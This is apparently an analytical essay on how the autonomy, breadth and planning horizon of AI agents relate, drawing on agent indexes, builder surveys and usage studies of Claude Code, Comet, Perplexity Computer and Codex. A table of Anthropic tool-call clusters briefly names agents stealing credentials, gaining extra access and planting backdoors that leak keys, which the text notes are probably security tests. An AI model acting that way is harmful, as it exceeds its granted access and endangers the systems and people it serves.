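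Comet's range of L4 to L5 reflects the annotator's uncertainty. The two levels differ in whether the agent asks for approval, and the annotator had never seen Comet do so. Staufer and colleagues report that four browser agents ask before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Testing Comet on a purchase would probably show whether it asks. The method used to turn these four kinds of range into single scores will affect any correlation with another dimension.

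The cards contain almost nothing about planning horizon. The autonomy field is meant to cover planning depth too, but of the four entries, only Claude Code's mentions planning, and it describes the agent only as able to plan actions and take multiple steps. None of the entries gives a number of steps or a length of time. Agentforce may well run shorter jobs than ChatGPT Agent, but the entries don't include enough information to compare the two.

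### The 13 agents at "frontier" autonomy

According to the Index's website, 13 of the 30 agents exhibit "frontier levels of autonomy", and only four of the 13 have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. The Index's *Further Details* page lists those four as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The website doesn't list the other nine or define "frontier".

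The published levels allow a partial check. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent both stop at L4, so the label can't be reserved for L5. It may instead cover every product that can reach L4 in some mode. Seven products have a published level that high: Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent, Comet, Atlas, Agentforce, Breeze, and Perplexity through Deep Research. Browser Use must also be at L4 or above because its users have no way to step in, and so must the six enterprise platforms whose agents complete tasks with nobody involved. That makes 14, or 15 with Codex, which is one of the four named products.

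So the simplest rule gives at least 15, but the website has 13. Staufer and colleagues may have left out Deep Research because it is only one mode of Perplexity, or scored Agentforce at L3, as in their chart, instead of L3–L4, as on its card. Either choice would be reasonable, but they document neither. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use also doesn't match the name of any of the 30 entries. The count supports only the claim that around half of these products can work with little or no human input in at least one mode, not that 13 products usually work that way.

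### Autonomy and breadth of action

This section infers how breadth relates to autonomy from Staufer and colleagues' descriptions, because they neither score breadth nor compare it with autonomy. They report three clusters of advertised use. Makers advertise 12 products, including both chat and enterprise products, for research and synthesizing information. Makers advertise 11 products, mainly enterprise ones, for automating business workflows in areas such as sales, support and human resources. Makers advertise the other seven, mostly browser agents, for operating websites and apps to fill in forms, place orders and make bookings.

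Chat assistants cover many uses at low autonomy. Deployed enterprise agents reach L5, but their actions are more constrained and their tools have more guardrails. Eight of the 13 platforms act mainly by connecting to customer databases and updating records. Breeze agents work mostly inside the customer's databases and tools, and Staufer and colleagues point out that this limits the damage they can do outside the company. Browser agents can in principle use any website that a person can, and some do so with high autonomy.

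Breadth and autonomy don't consistently rise together across agent types. Chat assistants are broader than deployed enterprise agents but less autonomous, while browser agents are broader and at least as autonomous. Chat assistants and browser agents are both broad, so their autonomy levels should be close if breadth drove autonomy or the reverse, but the reported levels don't overlap. On this evidence, autonomy is more closely related to the type of interface than to breadth.

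Interface type is only a rough guide to autonomy. ChatGPT Agent is a chat product and Atlas is a browser, but both are L2–L4. Perplexity's search assistant and its Deep Research mode share an interface but are three levels apart. How the work starts may be a better predictor. An ordinary chat assistant needs a new message for every turn, Deep Research and Comet need one message for a whole job, and a deployed enterprise agent may need none because an incoming email starts it. This pattern is partly true by definition, since Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role and an agent that starts without a user has little chance to consult one. But the definition doesn't require such an agent to be either narrow or general, so the pattern is still informative about breadth.

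The result for enterprise agents also depends on what counts as one agent. Agentforce is broad as a platform, and Salesforce advertises eight quite different uses for it. Twelve of the 13 enterprise products also support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, so customers can extend what their agents reach. But an Agentforce agent that a company builds to schedule appointments is narrow. The card combines the uses of the whole platform with the autonomy of the best single agent that someone could build on it. Agentforce would be recorded as fairly autonomous either way, but as broad if judged by the card and narrow if judged by the scheduling agent alone, which leads to opposite conclusions about whether breadth and autonomy rise together.

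Advertised use is a weak measure of breadth. Perplexity has an obvious interest in its slogan, "Everything that can be delegated", while Anthropic's label "coding agent" understates what Claude Code can do. Staufer and colleagues included Claude Code because it can do much more than code. It has the narrowest advertised use of the four products in the table, but it might be among the broadest if ranked by what it can reach through a computer's files and commands. The Index also doesn't test how well the agents do their various jobs, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of generality requires. It is closer to a record of reach, meaning the places where an agent can act.

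### Has autonomy risen along with releases?

According to the summary of findings and the Further Details page on the Index's website, agent releases accelerated sharply in 2024 and 2025 and "autonomy levels are rising in parallel". In the Cambridge press release, lead author Leon Staufer similarly describes agents as "getting more autonomous and more capable of acting in the real world".

The evidence for the first half of the claim is good. Twenty-four of the 30 products were released or received major agentic updates in those two years, and Staufer and colleagues chart each product's first release by type and the number of releases per month. The paper has no chart or table of autonomy by date to support the second half. The Further Details page follows the claim with the autonomy levels of browser and enterprise agents, which show that types of product differ but not that any of them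 has changed.

The Index gives products' release dates, but its autonomy levels describe what they could do at the end of 2025, so plotting one against the other would not reliably show how autonomy changed over time. ChatGPT's release date is 2022, for example, but its autonomy level reflects the tools and research modes OpenAI added later. Even if every product had become more autonomous through updates, the plot could still be flat.

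The four cards in the table allow a very small test of whether levels rise with release date. In order of release, Agentforce, Claude Code, Comet and ChatGPT Agent have highest levels of 4, 4, 5 and 4. Among the six pairs of products, the later one has the higher level in two pairs and the lower level in one, and three pairs tie, so Kendall's tau is (2 − 1) / 6, or about 0.17. Their lowest levels, counting Agentforce only as deployed, are 3, 1, 4 and 2, which give a tau of exactly 0. Four products can't establish a trend or rule one out, but these four show no steady rise.

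Comparisons within one company give the claim more support. Perplexity's search assistant dates from 2022 and is L2, while Comet, released in July 2025, is L4–L5. ChatGPT also dates from 2022 and is L1–L3 as an assistant, while ChatGPT Agent, from July 2025, is L2–L4. In both cases the newer product can do more without its user. But the older products are still available, so these two companies have extended the range of autonomy they offer upwards, which is probably a more accurate description than a general rise.

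A shift in the mix of products could also raise average autonomy. Enterprise platforms arrived later than chat agents, and deployed enterprise agents score higher than chat assistants, so the average for new releases could have risen even if no type of product became more autonomous. This explanation works only if enterprise products are scored as deployed, because at their design level of L1–L2 they would pull the average down.

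The 2025 AI Agent Index can't be compared directly with the earlier index by Casper and colleagues, which covered 67 agents, because Staufer and colleagues kept only nine fields unaltered, reworked 16, added 16 and deleted eight. They also rewrote the entry rules to select highly agentic products with a large impact, so a higher average in the newer index would partly reflect the new rules.

Staufer and colleagues have posted all the annotations as spreadsheets on Zenodo, a public research archive (record 18701930), so the comparison above could be extended to all 30 products in an afternoon. That comparison would still be between release dates and levels at the end of 2025. Testing whether levels rose would require levels for the same products at two dates.

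A second edition with the same fields could supply those, but there is no sign of a 2026 edition. In late August 2026, the AI Agent Index's browsing page was still headed "2025 Edition" and had the same 30 agents and 45 fields. Staufer and colleagues accept corrections to individual entries through a form, but the entry rules still refer to 31 December 2025. The index doesn't include OpenClaw, an agent that Staufer and colleagues mention as a source of new attention and concern in early 2026.

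## What appears when narrow agents are counted too?

Staufer and colleagues left out specialist agents, so their catalogue can't show whether these get more or less autonomy than general-purpose agents. The first AI Agent Index covers a wider range of agents, as do several surveys and interview studies with people who build or use agents at work, but these sources record supervision and length of run less precisely.

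### The market in late 2024

Casper and colleagues' *The AI Agent Index* describes 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code or Perplexity released Comet. They found candidates through web searches, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and other people's lists. They drafted an entry for each system and sent it to the developer for correction, and 36% of developers replied.

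To qualify, a system had to have clearly more agency than ChatGPT-4o, judged on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, and be either open source or in commercial or other consequential use. The first edition, unlike the 2025 one, set no minimum for popularity or company value, and 18 of its 67 systems come from academic projects. Casper and colleagues also chose to include a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3, so not every entry is a deployed agent.

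The rules on scope were looser than in the 2025 edition, but they still excluded very narrow agents. Casper and colleagues rejected systems that couldn't handle a diverse range of tasks, such as MentatBot, which proposes solutions to requests in code repositories. They also rejected many customer service agents. As a result, this sample also includes few agents with low generality.

The 67 systems were sorted into six categories: software engineering, computer use, universal, research, robotics and other. "Other" covers niche agents such as LinkedIn's agents for recruiters. Fifty systems (74.6%) specialise in software engineering or computer use. The combined figure doesn't help answer this question, because computer-use agents are meant to operate any interface a person can, while software engineering agents mostly write code. Counted separately, the categories could give a crude ranking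 of generality.

That ranking can't be compared with anything, because none of the 33 fields in each entry scores autonomy, generality or planning horizon. The closest field to horizon covers reasoning, planning and memory, but it records the techniques a system uses rather than the length of its plans. The fields on guardrails, monitoring and shutdown are relevant to autonomy, but they contain written notes. Without scores, nobody can calculate a rank correlation for any pair of dimensions.

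A researcher could read all 67 entries and assign the scores now, but two features of the data would make this difficult. Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" where they found no information, so if an entry lists no approval step, the agent may run without approval or its developer may not have documented the step. According to the AI Agent Index website, each named system also has a single entry covering all its releases and configurations, so an agent with both a supervised and an automatic mode would need one score for both.

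### What builders say about agents in production

Companies run many agents that never appear in a public catalogue. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Of 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so many results are based on 60 to 70 answers and some on about 30.

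Pan and colleagues publicised the survey at an AI agent summit, through an online course at UC Berkeley, at a practitioners' meetup and on social media. They asked anyone who had worked on several agents to answer about either the one they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users, which favours mature systems. They found the interview teams through their own professional contacts and at events, and 15 of the 20 teams work at late-stage or mature organisations. They present their results as evidence of how builders approach deployment, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

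This sample reaches further down both scales than the 2025 AI Agent Index. A system counted if its builder would call it an agent, "agentic" or an assistant, with no minimum level of autonomy. Most of the interviewed teams' agents do one kind of work, such as automating insurance claims, optimising database queries, or completing code and correcting syntax errors. The broadest are described as helping with software development end to end, or assisting cloud engineers and business staff.

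The survey's information on scope is weaker. Respondents listed keywords for their agent's domain, and Pan and colleagues grouped these into categories. The deployed agents span 26 domains, led by technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%). An earlier version of the paper put technology at 24.6% and corporate services at 23.2%, so the shares depend heavily on how the labels are assigned. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one system can have several labels, but a system with several labels can still be narrow. A program that only matches invoices to payments, for example, could reasonably count as both finance and corporate services.

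### Steps before a person is needed

Pan and colleagues asked how many steps or cycles the system can run before it needs user input. A step is a single action, such as calling a model or using a tool. Sixty builders of deployed agents answered. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the "hundreds or more" row is the remainder after subtracting the other four.

| Steps before user input | Systems | Share |
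|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 28 | 46.7% |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 21.7% |
| Tens | 10 | 16.7% |
| Hundreds or more | 5 | 8.3% |
| No limit | 4 | 6.7% |

About two thirds of these agents (68%) therefore stop within ten steps. The answers combine autonomy with planning horizon and measure neither exactly. An agent that asks for a password at step four and then works for another thirty steps belongs in the first row, despite its long plan. An agent with no limit may usually finish in five steps. About 7.5% of the deployed agents mainly serve other software, so the "user" is not always a person.

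Pan and colleagues also asked how long users can wait for a result. Of 53 builders, 66% accept minutes or longer, but only one (1.9%) accepts hours to days, according to the earlier version of the paper. These runs are mostly short in clock time, but they could be much longer in human working time, since the agents often do work that takes people hours.

When Pan and colleagues include prototypes and research systems, for a total of 89 answers, more agents run for tens of steps or without a limit. They conclude that builders deliberately restrict autonomy for production. This is plausible and the interviews support it, but the survey compares different systems at one time, so the same difference would appear if builders never tightened limits and long-running prototypes reached production less often.

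### Why builders limit autonomy

The interviewed teams attributed the limits to the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of an agent's own plans, and how long users will wait. They also capped the number of steps to control costs and keep the agent reliable. Many deployed their agents to colleagues first, because mistakes do less harm inside the company and someone is available to take over. Employees are the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents.

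Some teams limit what the agent can change instead of how long it can run. Six of the 20 teams give their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates failures in a company's software and proposes a plan, which engineers carry out. Three teams run their agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. One team's agent converts code to a newer version, tests the changes in the copy and merges them only after software checks pass. An agent confined in this way can take many steps alone with little risk, so a high step count doesn't show that its builders trust it with consequential actions.

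Supervision can also vary from one answer to the next. Seven teams use a second language model to score their agent's answers during use. The system automatically accepts answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. People also check a sample of the accepted answers, for example 5%. Such an agent has no single level of autonomy, because human involvement depends on each answer's score.

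### The missing comparison

Pan and colleagues asked about each system's domain, number of steps and user role (operator, approver, observer or "optimizer", a user who steps in to make corrections). A cross-tabulation of the answers could show whether broader agents run longer or have less supervision, but Pan and colleagues don't publish one.

The published totals can't replace one. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 60 agents in the table are broad and 30 are narrow. Forty-one stop within ten steps and 19 can go further. If all 19 of those are broad, the correlation between breadth and length of run is:

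φ = (19 × 30 − 11 × 0) / √(30 × 30 × 41 × 19) ≈ 0.68

If all 19 are narrow, the correlation is −0.68. Both cases give the same totals, so the finding that most production agents stop early is compatible with a strong positive or negative correlation.

### Later studies of supervision

For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software engineering. They placed each company on a six-level scale according to its most advanced practice in production.

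| Level | What it means | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use AI tools on their own initiative | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides AI assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle specific, bounded tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Agents share work across phases of development, under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a high-level request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and regenerate software alone | 0 |

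This scale is designed so that an agent's scope and independence increase together. An agent that does one small job without supervision has no obvious place on it, so the levels can't show whether the two go together in practice.

The interviews are more informative. At level 2, agents reviewed code, wrote documentation or analysed logs, and all four companies required a person to verify the results. One safety-regulated company required two evaluators for code review. At the single level 3 company, several agents worked together on a wider range of tasks, but people still had to judge whether the output was right. Supervision was no looser there despite the wider scope, but one company is very little evidence.

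Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues explain that verification is needed because automated tests can find faults in code but can't fully establish that the code does what its developers intended. Four of the companies had experimental systems that went beyond their production practice. One system broke down malfunction scenarios, assessed their severity and produced a table of requirements, with a person responsible only for the final evaluation. The company couldn't put it into safety-related use because it couldn't document the limits of the system's behaviour. As in Pan and colleagues' survey, agents had more freedom in experiments than in production.

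People may also supervise small jobs more loosely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them at the same technology company, who delegated fairly small tasks. The small tasks made it optional to watch the agent live and easier to review the work afterwards. If that holds generally, agents with short tasks would run with less live supervision than agents with long ones, which would work against autonomy and planning horizon rising together. The study can't test this because it has no group with long tasks.

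*Let the Agent Do It* (2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they supervise agentic assistants. Of the respondents, 30.8% review changes step by step, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. These add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must use more than one approach. The study's interviews suggest that this is because participants watch more or less closely depending on risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. A single autonomy score per product would average over these differences.

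Most of this evidence comes from software engineering. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) catalogues 102 consumer products that companies market as agents, but it leaves out products made only for developers or specialists. It sorts the 102 by advertised use, which doesn't show how closely people supervise them.

Official figures for British finance cover AI in general, not only agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, a news report on the survey, 55% of AI use cases involve some automated decision-making, and 24% of those are semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all use cases are fully autonomous. Foundation models, the large general-purpose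 models behind most current agents, account for 17% of use cases, so most of these systems are not agents of that kind. The regulators are working on an updated survey, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

### Scope against supervision

The studies contain enough detail to look for an example of each combination of scope and supervision. In the table, a narrow agent does one kind of job and a broad one does several unrelated kinds. Supervision is close if a person directs the work or approves it before it takes effect. The narrow examples come from Pan and colleagues' interviews and the broad ones from the 2025 AI Agent Index.

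| | Closely supervised | Loosely supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | An agent that investigates software failures and proposes fixes, which engineers carry out | An agent that converts code to a newer version, tests it in an isolated copy and merges it after software checks |
| Broad | Opera Neon, a web browser whose agent asks the user for feedback and to confirm its plan | Comet, a web browser whose agent gives the user no real opportunity to step in while it works |

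The evidence that the code conversion agent works under loose supervision is incomplete. Pan and colleagues mention only software checks before the merge, but a person may also look at the result. Waymo's driverless car is a clearer case of a loosely supervised narrow agent.

Comet is the weakest example, because the evidence for its breadth comes largely from Perplexity's advertising and the Index leaves open whether it ever asks for approval. None of the production studies documents a broad agent that runs with little supervision. The closest finding is that 40.2% of practitioners let their assistants run largely unwatched, but that figure describes habits in software work and doesn't identify a product.

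All four combinations of scope and supervision seem to exist, so neither determines the other. But a correlation depends on how common each combination is, which one example of each can't show. Among agents that companies build for their own work, most are probably narrow and closely supervised, since many stop within ten steps. Among consumer browser agents, broad scope with loose supervision is easier to find. Pooling the two groups could produce a positive correlation between breadth and autonomy that neither group shows alone.

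## What do records of actual use show?

Usage records come closer to showing how common each combination of scope and supervision is, because they cover what people delegated and how closely they supervised it. The companies that run the agents hold most of these records and publish only summaries, usually based on an AI model's classification of the transcripts. Outsiders therefore can't reclassify the transcripts or cross-tabulate the data in new ways.

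### Tool calls on Anthropic's public interface

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public interface. Claude read each call in context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and scored it from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to follow a person's explicit instructions, and a high score means it operates independently. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic did not write criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgement, so it uses the scores to compare actions with one another.

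Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores within each. It published the clusters at the extremes of the two scales.

| Cluster of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing: gaining extra access and stealing credentials under cover of ordinary development | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Planting backdoors that leak access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine checks that a system is running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
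| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Autonomy and risk look like opposites in these ten clusters mostly because Anthropic picked clusters that were high on one or the other. In its plot of all the clusters, the great majority are low in risk but vary widely in autonomy, and a few are fairly high on both. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest clusters are security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the trades went through.

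An agent can have high autonomy without doing a complex job. Status checks, meeting reminders and email alerts are narrow routines with short plans, but Anthropic scored all three at 7.5 or higher for autonomy. Agents that enter machine learning models in data science competitions, which takes much longer, also scored above 6.

It is harder to tell whether this requires a general agent, because a cluster describes a kind of action and not the agent behind it. A simple scheduling program could send the meeting reminder, but so could a broad assistant that runs on a timer and does other work the rest of the day. Anthropic can't tell the two apart because it can't link the calls into sessions.

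Claude also judged how complex the goal behind each call was and whether a person was involved. A person was involved in 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. So autonomy and goal complexity rose together in this sample. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more. It can't check the second explanation because it can't see how long each user has worked with agents.

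Both percentages are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled nobody as involved, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was. On the other hand, a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

The percentages are also shares of calls, not jobs. Suppose that agents carry out ten complex jobs. People supervise nine of them, which take 20 calls each, and the tenth runs alone for 90 calls. A person is involved in 180 of the 270 calls, or 67%, but in 90% of the jobs. A few very long unattended jobs could produce a gap like Anthropic's even if people supervised most of the complex jobs as closely as the simple ones.

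Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. Use is also concentrated in programming beyond Anthropic's customers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, cites an analysis of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. In that analysis, programming made up 58% of the tokens (the units of text that models read and write).

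### Turns in Claude Code

Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so only a very small share of turns got longer.

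Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain why the longest turns grew longer, since the rise was smooth, with no jump when new models came out. That is plausible, but the chart shows a seven-day average and people may switch to new models gradually, and both would blur a jump. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that the number of users doubled by mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length can therefore change because different people are using the product, even if no one uses it differently.

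Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic suggests that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an experienced user looks like an observer (L5) if judged by approvals, but more like a collaborator (L2) if judged by interruptions.

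The rise in automatic approval may partly reflect who keeps using the product. Anthropic's study, published on 18 February 2026, included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Complex tasks also look different in Claude Code than on the public interface. In 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and users interrupted more often too. Both this and the drop in human involvement from 87% to 67% on the public interface can be true, because complex turns contain more tool calls. For example, a simple turn might take 2 calls, with Claude stopping to ask in one turn out of 20, while a complex turn might take 30 calls, with Claude stopping in one turn out of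 10. Claude would then stop twice as often per turn on complex work but average 300 calls between stops instead of 40, so autonomy would fall with complexity when measured per turn but rise when measured per call.

Claude's reasons for stopping show that one product spans several levels of autonomy. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. These stops resemble L3, where the user is a consultant. It stopped for missing credentials in 12% of cases and for approval in 11%. These stops resemble L4, where the user is an approver.

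Use by Anthropic's staff provides the clearest sign of several measures improving together. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These users are unusually skilled and work for the company that makes the product, and the figures cover task difficulty and supervision but not plan length.

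### Who decides within a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each of roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credit each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

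The study also counts how many actions Claude takes after each prompt. This is a closer measure of planning horizon than clock time is, because it doesn't depend on the model's speed. Claude averaged about 10 actions per prompt, and a few prompts led to more than 100. The average was about 8 when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

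This is the most direct evidence on Claude Code about whether autonomy and length of run go together, and it suggests that they do. Part of the link is automatic, because each extra action brings small decisions about how to carry it out, and Claude usually makes them. A long run therefore raises Claude's share of execution decisions by itself. The link with planning decisions is better evidence, because a long run doesn't change who chose the goal.

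Neither count quite measures planning horizon. If people make most of the planning decisions, a run of ten actions may largely carry out a plan that a person chose. An agent doing that has a shorter horizon than one that planned the ten actions itself.

Runs are also longer when the user knows more about the task. The study rates expertise in the task at hand, not experience with Claude Code, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must enforce. Novices' prompts led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, and experts' prompts to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. After allowing for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic estimates that each step up its five-point expertise scale is associated with 9% more actions. Four such steps would raise 5 actions to only about 7, so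 much of the gap between novices and experts seems to come from differences in the work they bring and the models they use.

The range of work widened over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. The estimated value of an average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. Anthropic reports only an average number of actions per prompt for the whole period, so it isn't clear whether runs grew longer as the work broadened. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, such as scheduled jobs that start without a person typing a prompt. Such use makes up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and probably includes much of its most autonomous work.

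### What people ask Comet to do

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, is a better test of generality than Claude Code, whose range is too limited. The 2025 AI Agent Index rates Comet's agent at L4 to L5 but cites only advertising as evidence of its breadth. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 100,000 people who used the agent between 9 July and 22 October 2025 and classified all their agentic requests. A request counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application, such as email, so searching the web and summarising the results did not count.

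The classification groups 90 tasks into six topics. Productivity made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%, and most of the rest concerned careers and travel. About 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. These figures show that people use one highly autonomous product for many unrelated purposes.

Use was more concentrated than the list of tasks suggests, with the ten most common tasks accounting for 55% of requests. Six of those ten involve searching for or summarising something, such as products or course materials, and none of the ten is buying a product. People also tended to stay with the same topic from one request to the next. The product is general, but a typical user may use only a small part of its range.

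Yang and colleagues measure what people asked the agent to do, not how well it did it, so their data can't show generality in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense. The classifier that decides when to start the browser agent has a precision of 0.90, so about one in ten of the requests that started the agent may not have needed one.

The Comet data contain no measure of autonomy or planning horizon. Yang and colleagues warn against inferring a balance between automation and assistance from their results, because users may split a task and delegate only part of it. They also excluded the rare requests that triggered more than one call to the browser or to outside applications. This probably removed some requests that combined several applications, but it didn't remove every long task, because a single browser call can include many clicks.

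### The same request to two products

A later study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compares Perplexity's Search, which answers questions, with Computer, which Perplexity released in February 2026 to carry out tasks for users. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) matched sessions that began with nearly identical requests, so that differences in what people wanted wouldn't explain differences in how long each product worked. According to the abstract, Computer worked autonomously for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds, a ratio of about 47 to 1.

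The Daily Pac's *A new study from Harvard and Perplexity* (2026) reports that the study used 10,000 matched pairs of sessions from a 90-day window and included Computer sessions only if they used tools to take action, such as running code. Excluding sessions in which Computer only answered a question probably lengthens its average. Computer's requests also crossed occupational boundaries more often than Search's (59% against 50%), and about 23% of them concerned a type of work task that the same users had never sent to Search.

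Here the product with more autonomy also ran longer and attracted somewhat broader use, as we'd expect if all three dimensions rose together. But two products are too few for a correlation, because with only one pair to compare, Kendall's tau must be 1 or −1 unless the products tie. The 23% figure also covers only one of the two shares needed for a fair comparison of breadth, since people presumably send Search some kinds of request that they never send to Computer. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the study includes no competing product.

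### How long are the jobs people give Codex?

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It measures the length of a request by the time an experienced person would need for the task, the same kind of unit as METR's time horizon. An AI model estimates that time from the text of the request. The sample is 0.1% of individual account holders who let OpenAI train models on their data.

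In December 2025, 35.4% of these users sent at least one request that would take a person an hour or more. In May 2026, 70.2% did. Over the same period, the share who sent a request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

These shares depend on how many requests people send as well as how long the requested jobs are, since someone who sends more requests has more chances to send a long one. If all users sent the same number of requests and the mix of job lengths never changed, requests per user would have to grow about 2.8-fold to explain the rise at one hour and about 14-fold to explain the rise at eight hours. One growth rate can't explain both, so the mix probably shifted towards longer jobs. The estimate covers only what people asked for and doesn't show whether Codex completed the jobs.

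The first message of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour, which suggests that people hand over a large piece of work and then refine it. An average over all messages would therefore understate a session's planning horizon.

Johnston and colleagues also compare individual users, users at other organisations and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's staff used Codex for the widest range of work, including recruiting, sales and planning, and used it most intensively. Of these staff, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point in a week, while about two thirds of outside users never ran two at once. This is consistent with the breadth and scale of delegation rising together across groups of users. But there are only three groups, and OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and had training sessions in using Codex, which could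 explain both the breadth and the scale of their use.

Codex's running time is a poor guide to its planning horizon. At the 99th percentile, OpenAI's staff had about 71 hours of agent work in a day. That total combines agents working in parallel, equivalent to about three running around the clock, so it doesn't mean that any agent followed a 71-hour plan. The study's usage measures also leave out approvals and interruptions, so they can't show whether longer jobs had less supervision.

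### What autonomy means in each record

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) correlates autonomy with token use, which is related to length. A classifier rated Claude's freedom to decide from 1 to 5, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for each of more than 30 kinds of output, such as translations, presentations and apps. On Claude's chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, kinds of output with more autonomy also used more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68.

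Software counts tokens directly, so this figure avoids the problem of one model scoring both variables. But tokens measure the volume of text, not the length of a plan, and a single step can use many tokens if it involves reading a long document. The correlation is also between averages for each kind of output, so it could be much weaker across individual conversations.

In the same report, autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap over all conversations was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. Among conversations that produced a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Anthropic's Sonnet models. This supports Feng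 and colleagues' view that the product's design affects autonomy separately from the model's ability.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 ordinary chats on Claude's website from April and May 2026, excluding Claude Code and Cowork. It used a scale from AI acting alone to complete human control. The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%. Claude worked this independently much more often when converting documents from one format to another (53.3%) and creating presentations (58.7%).

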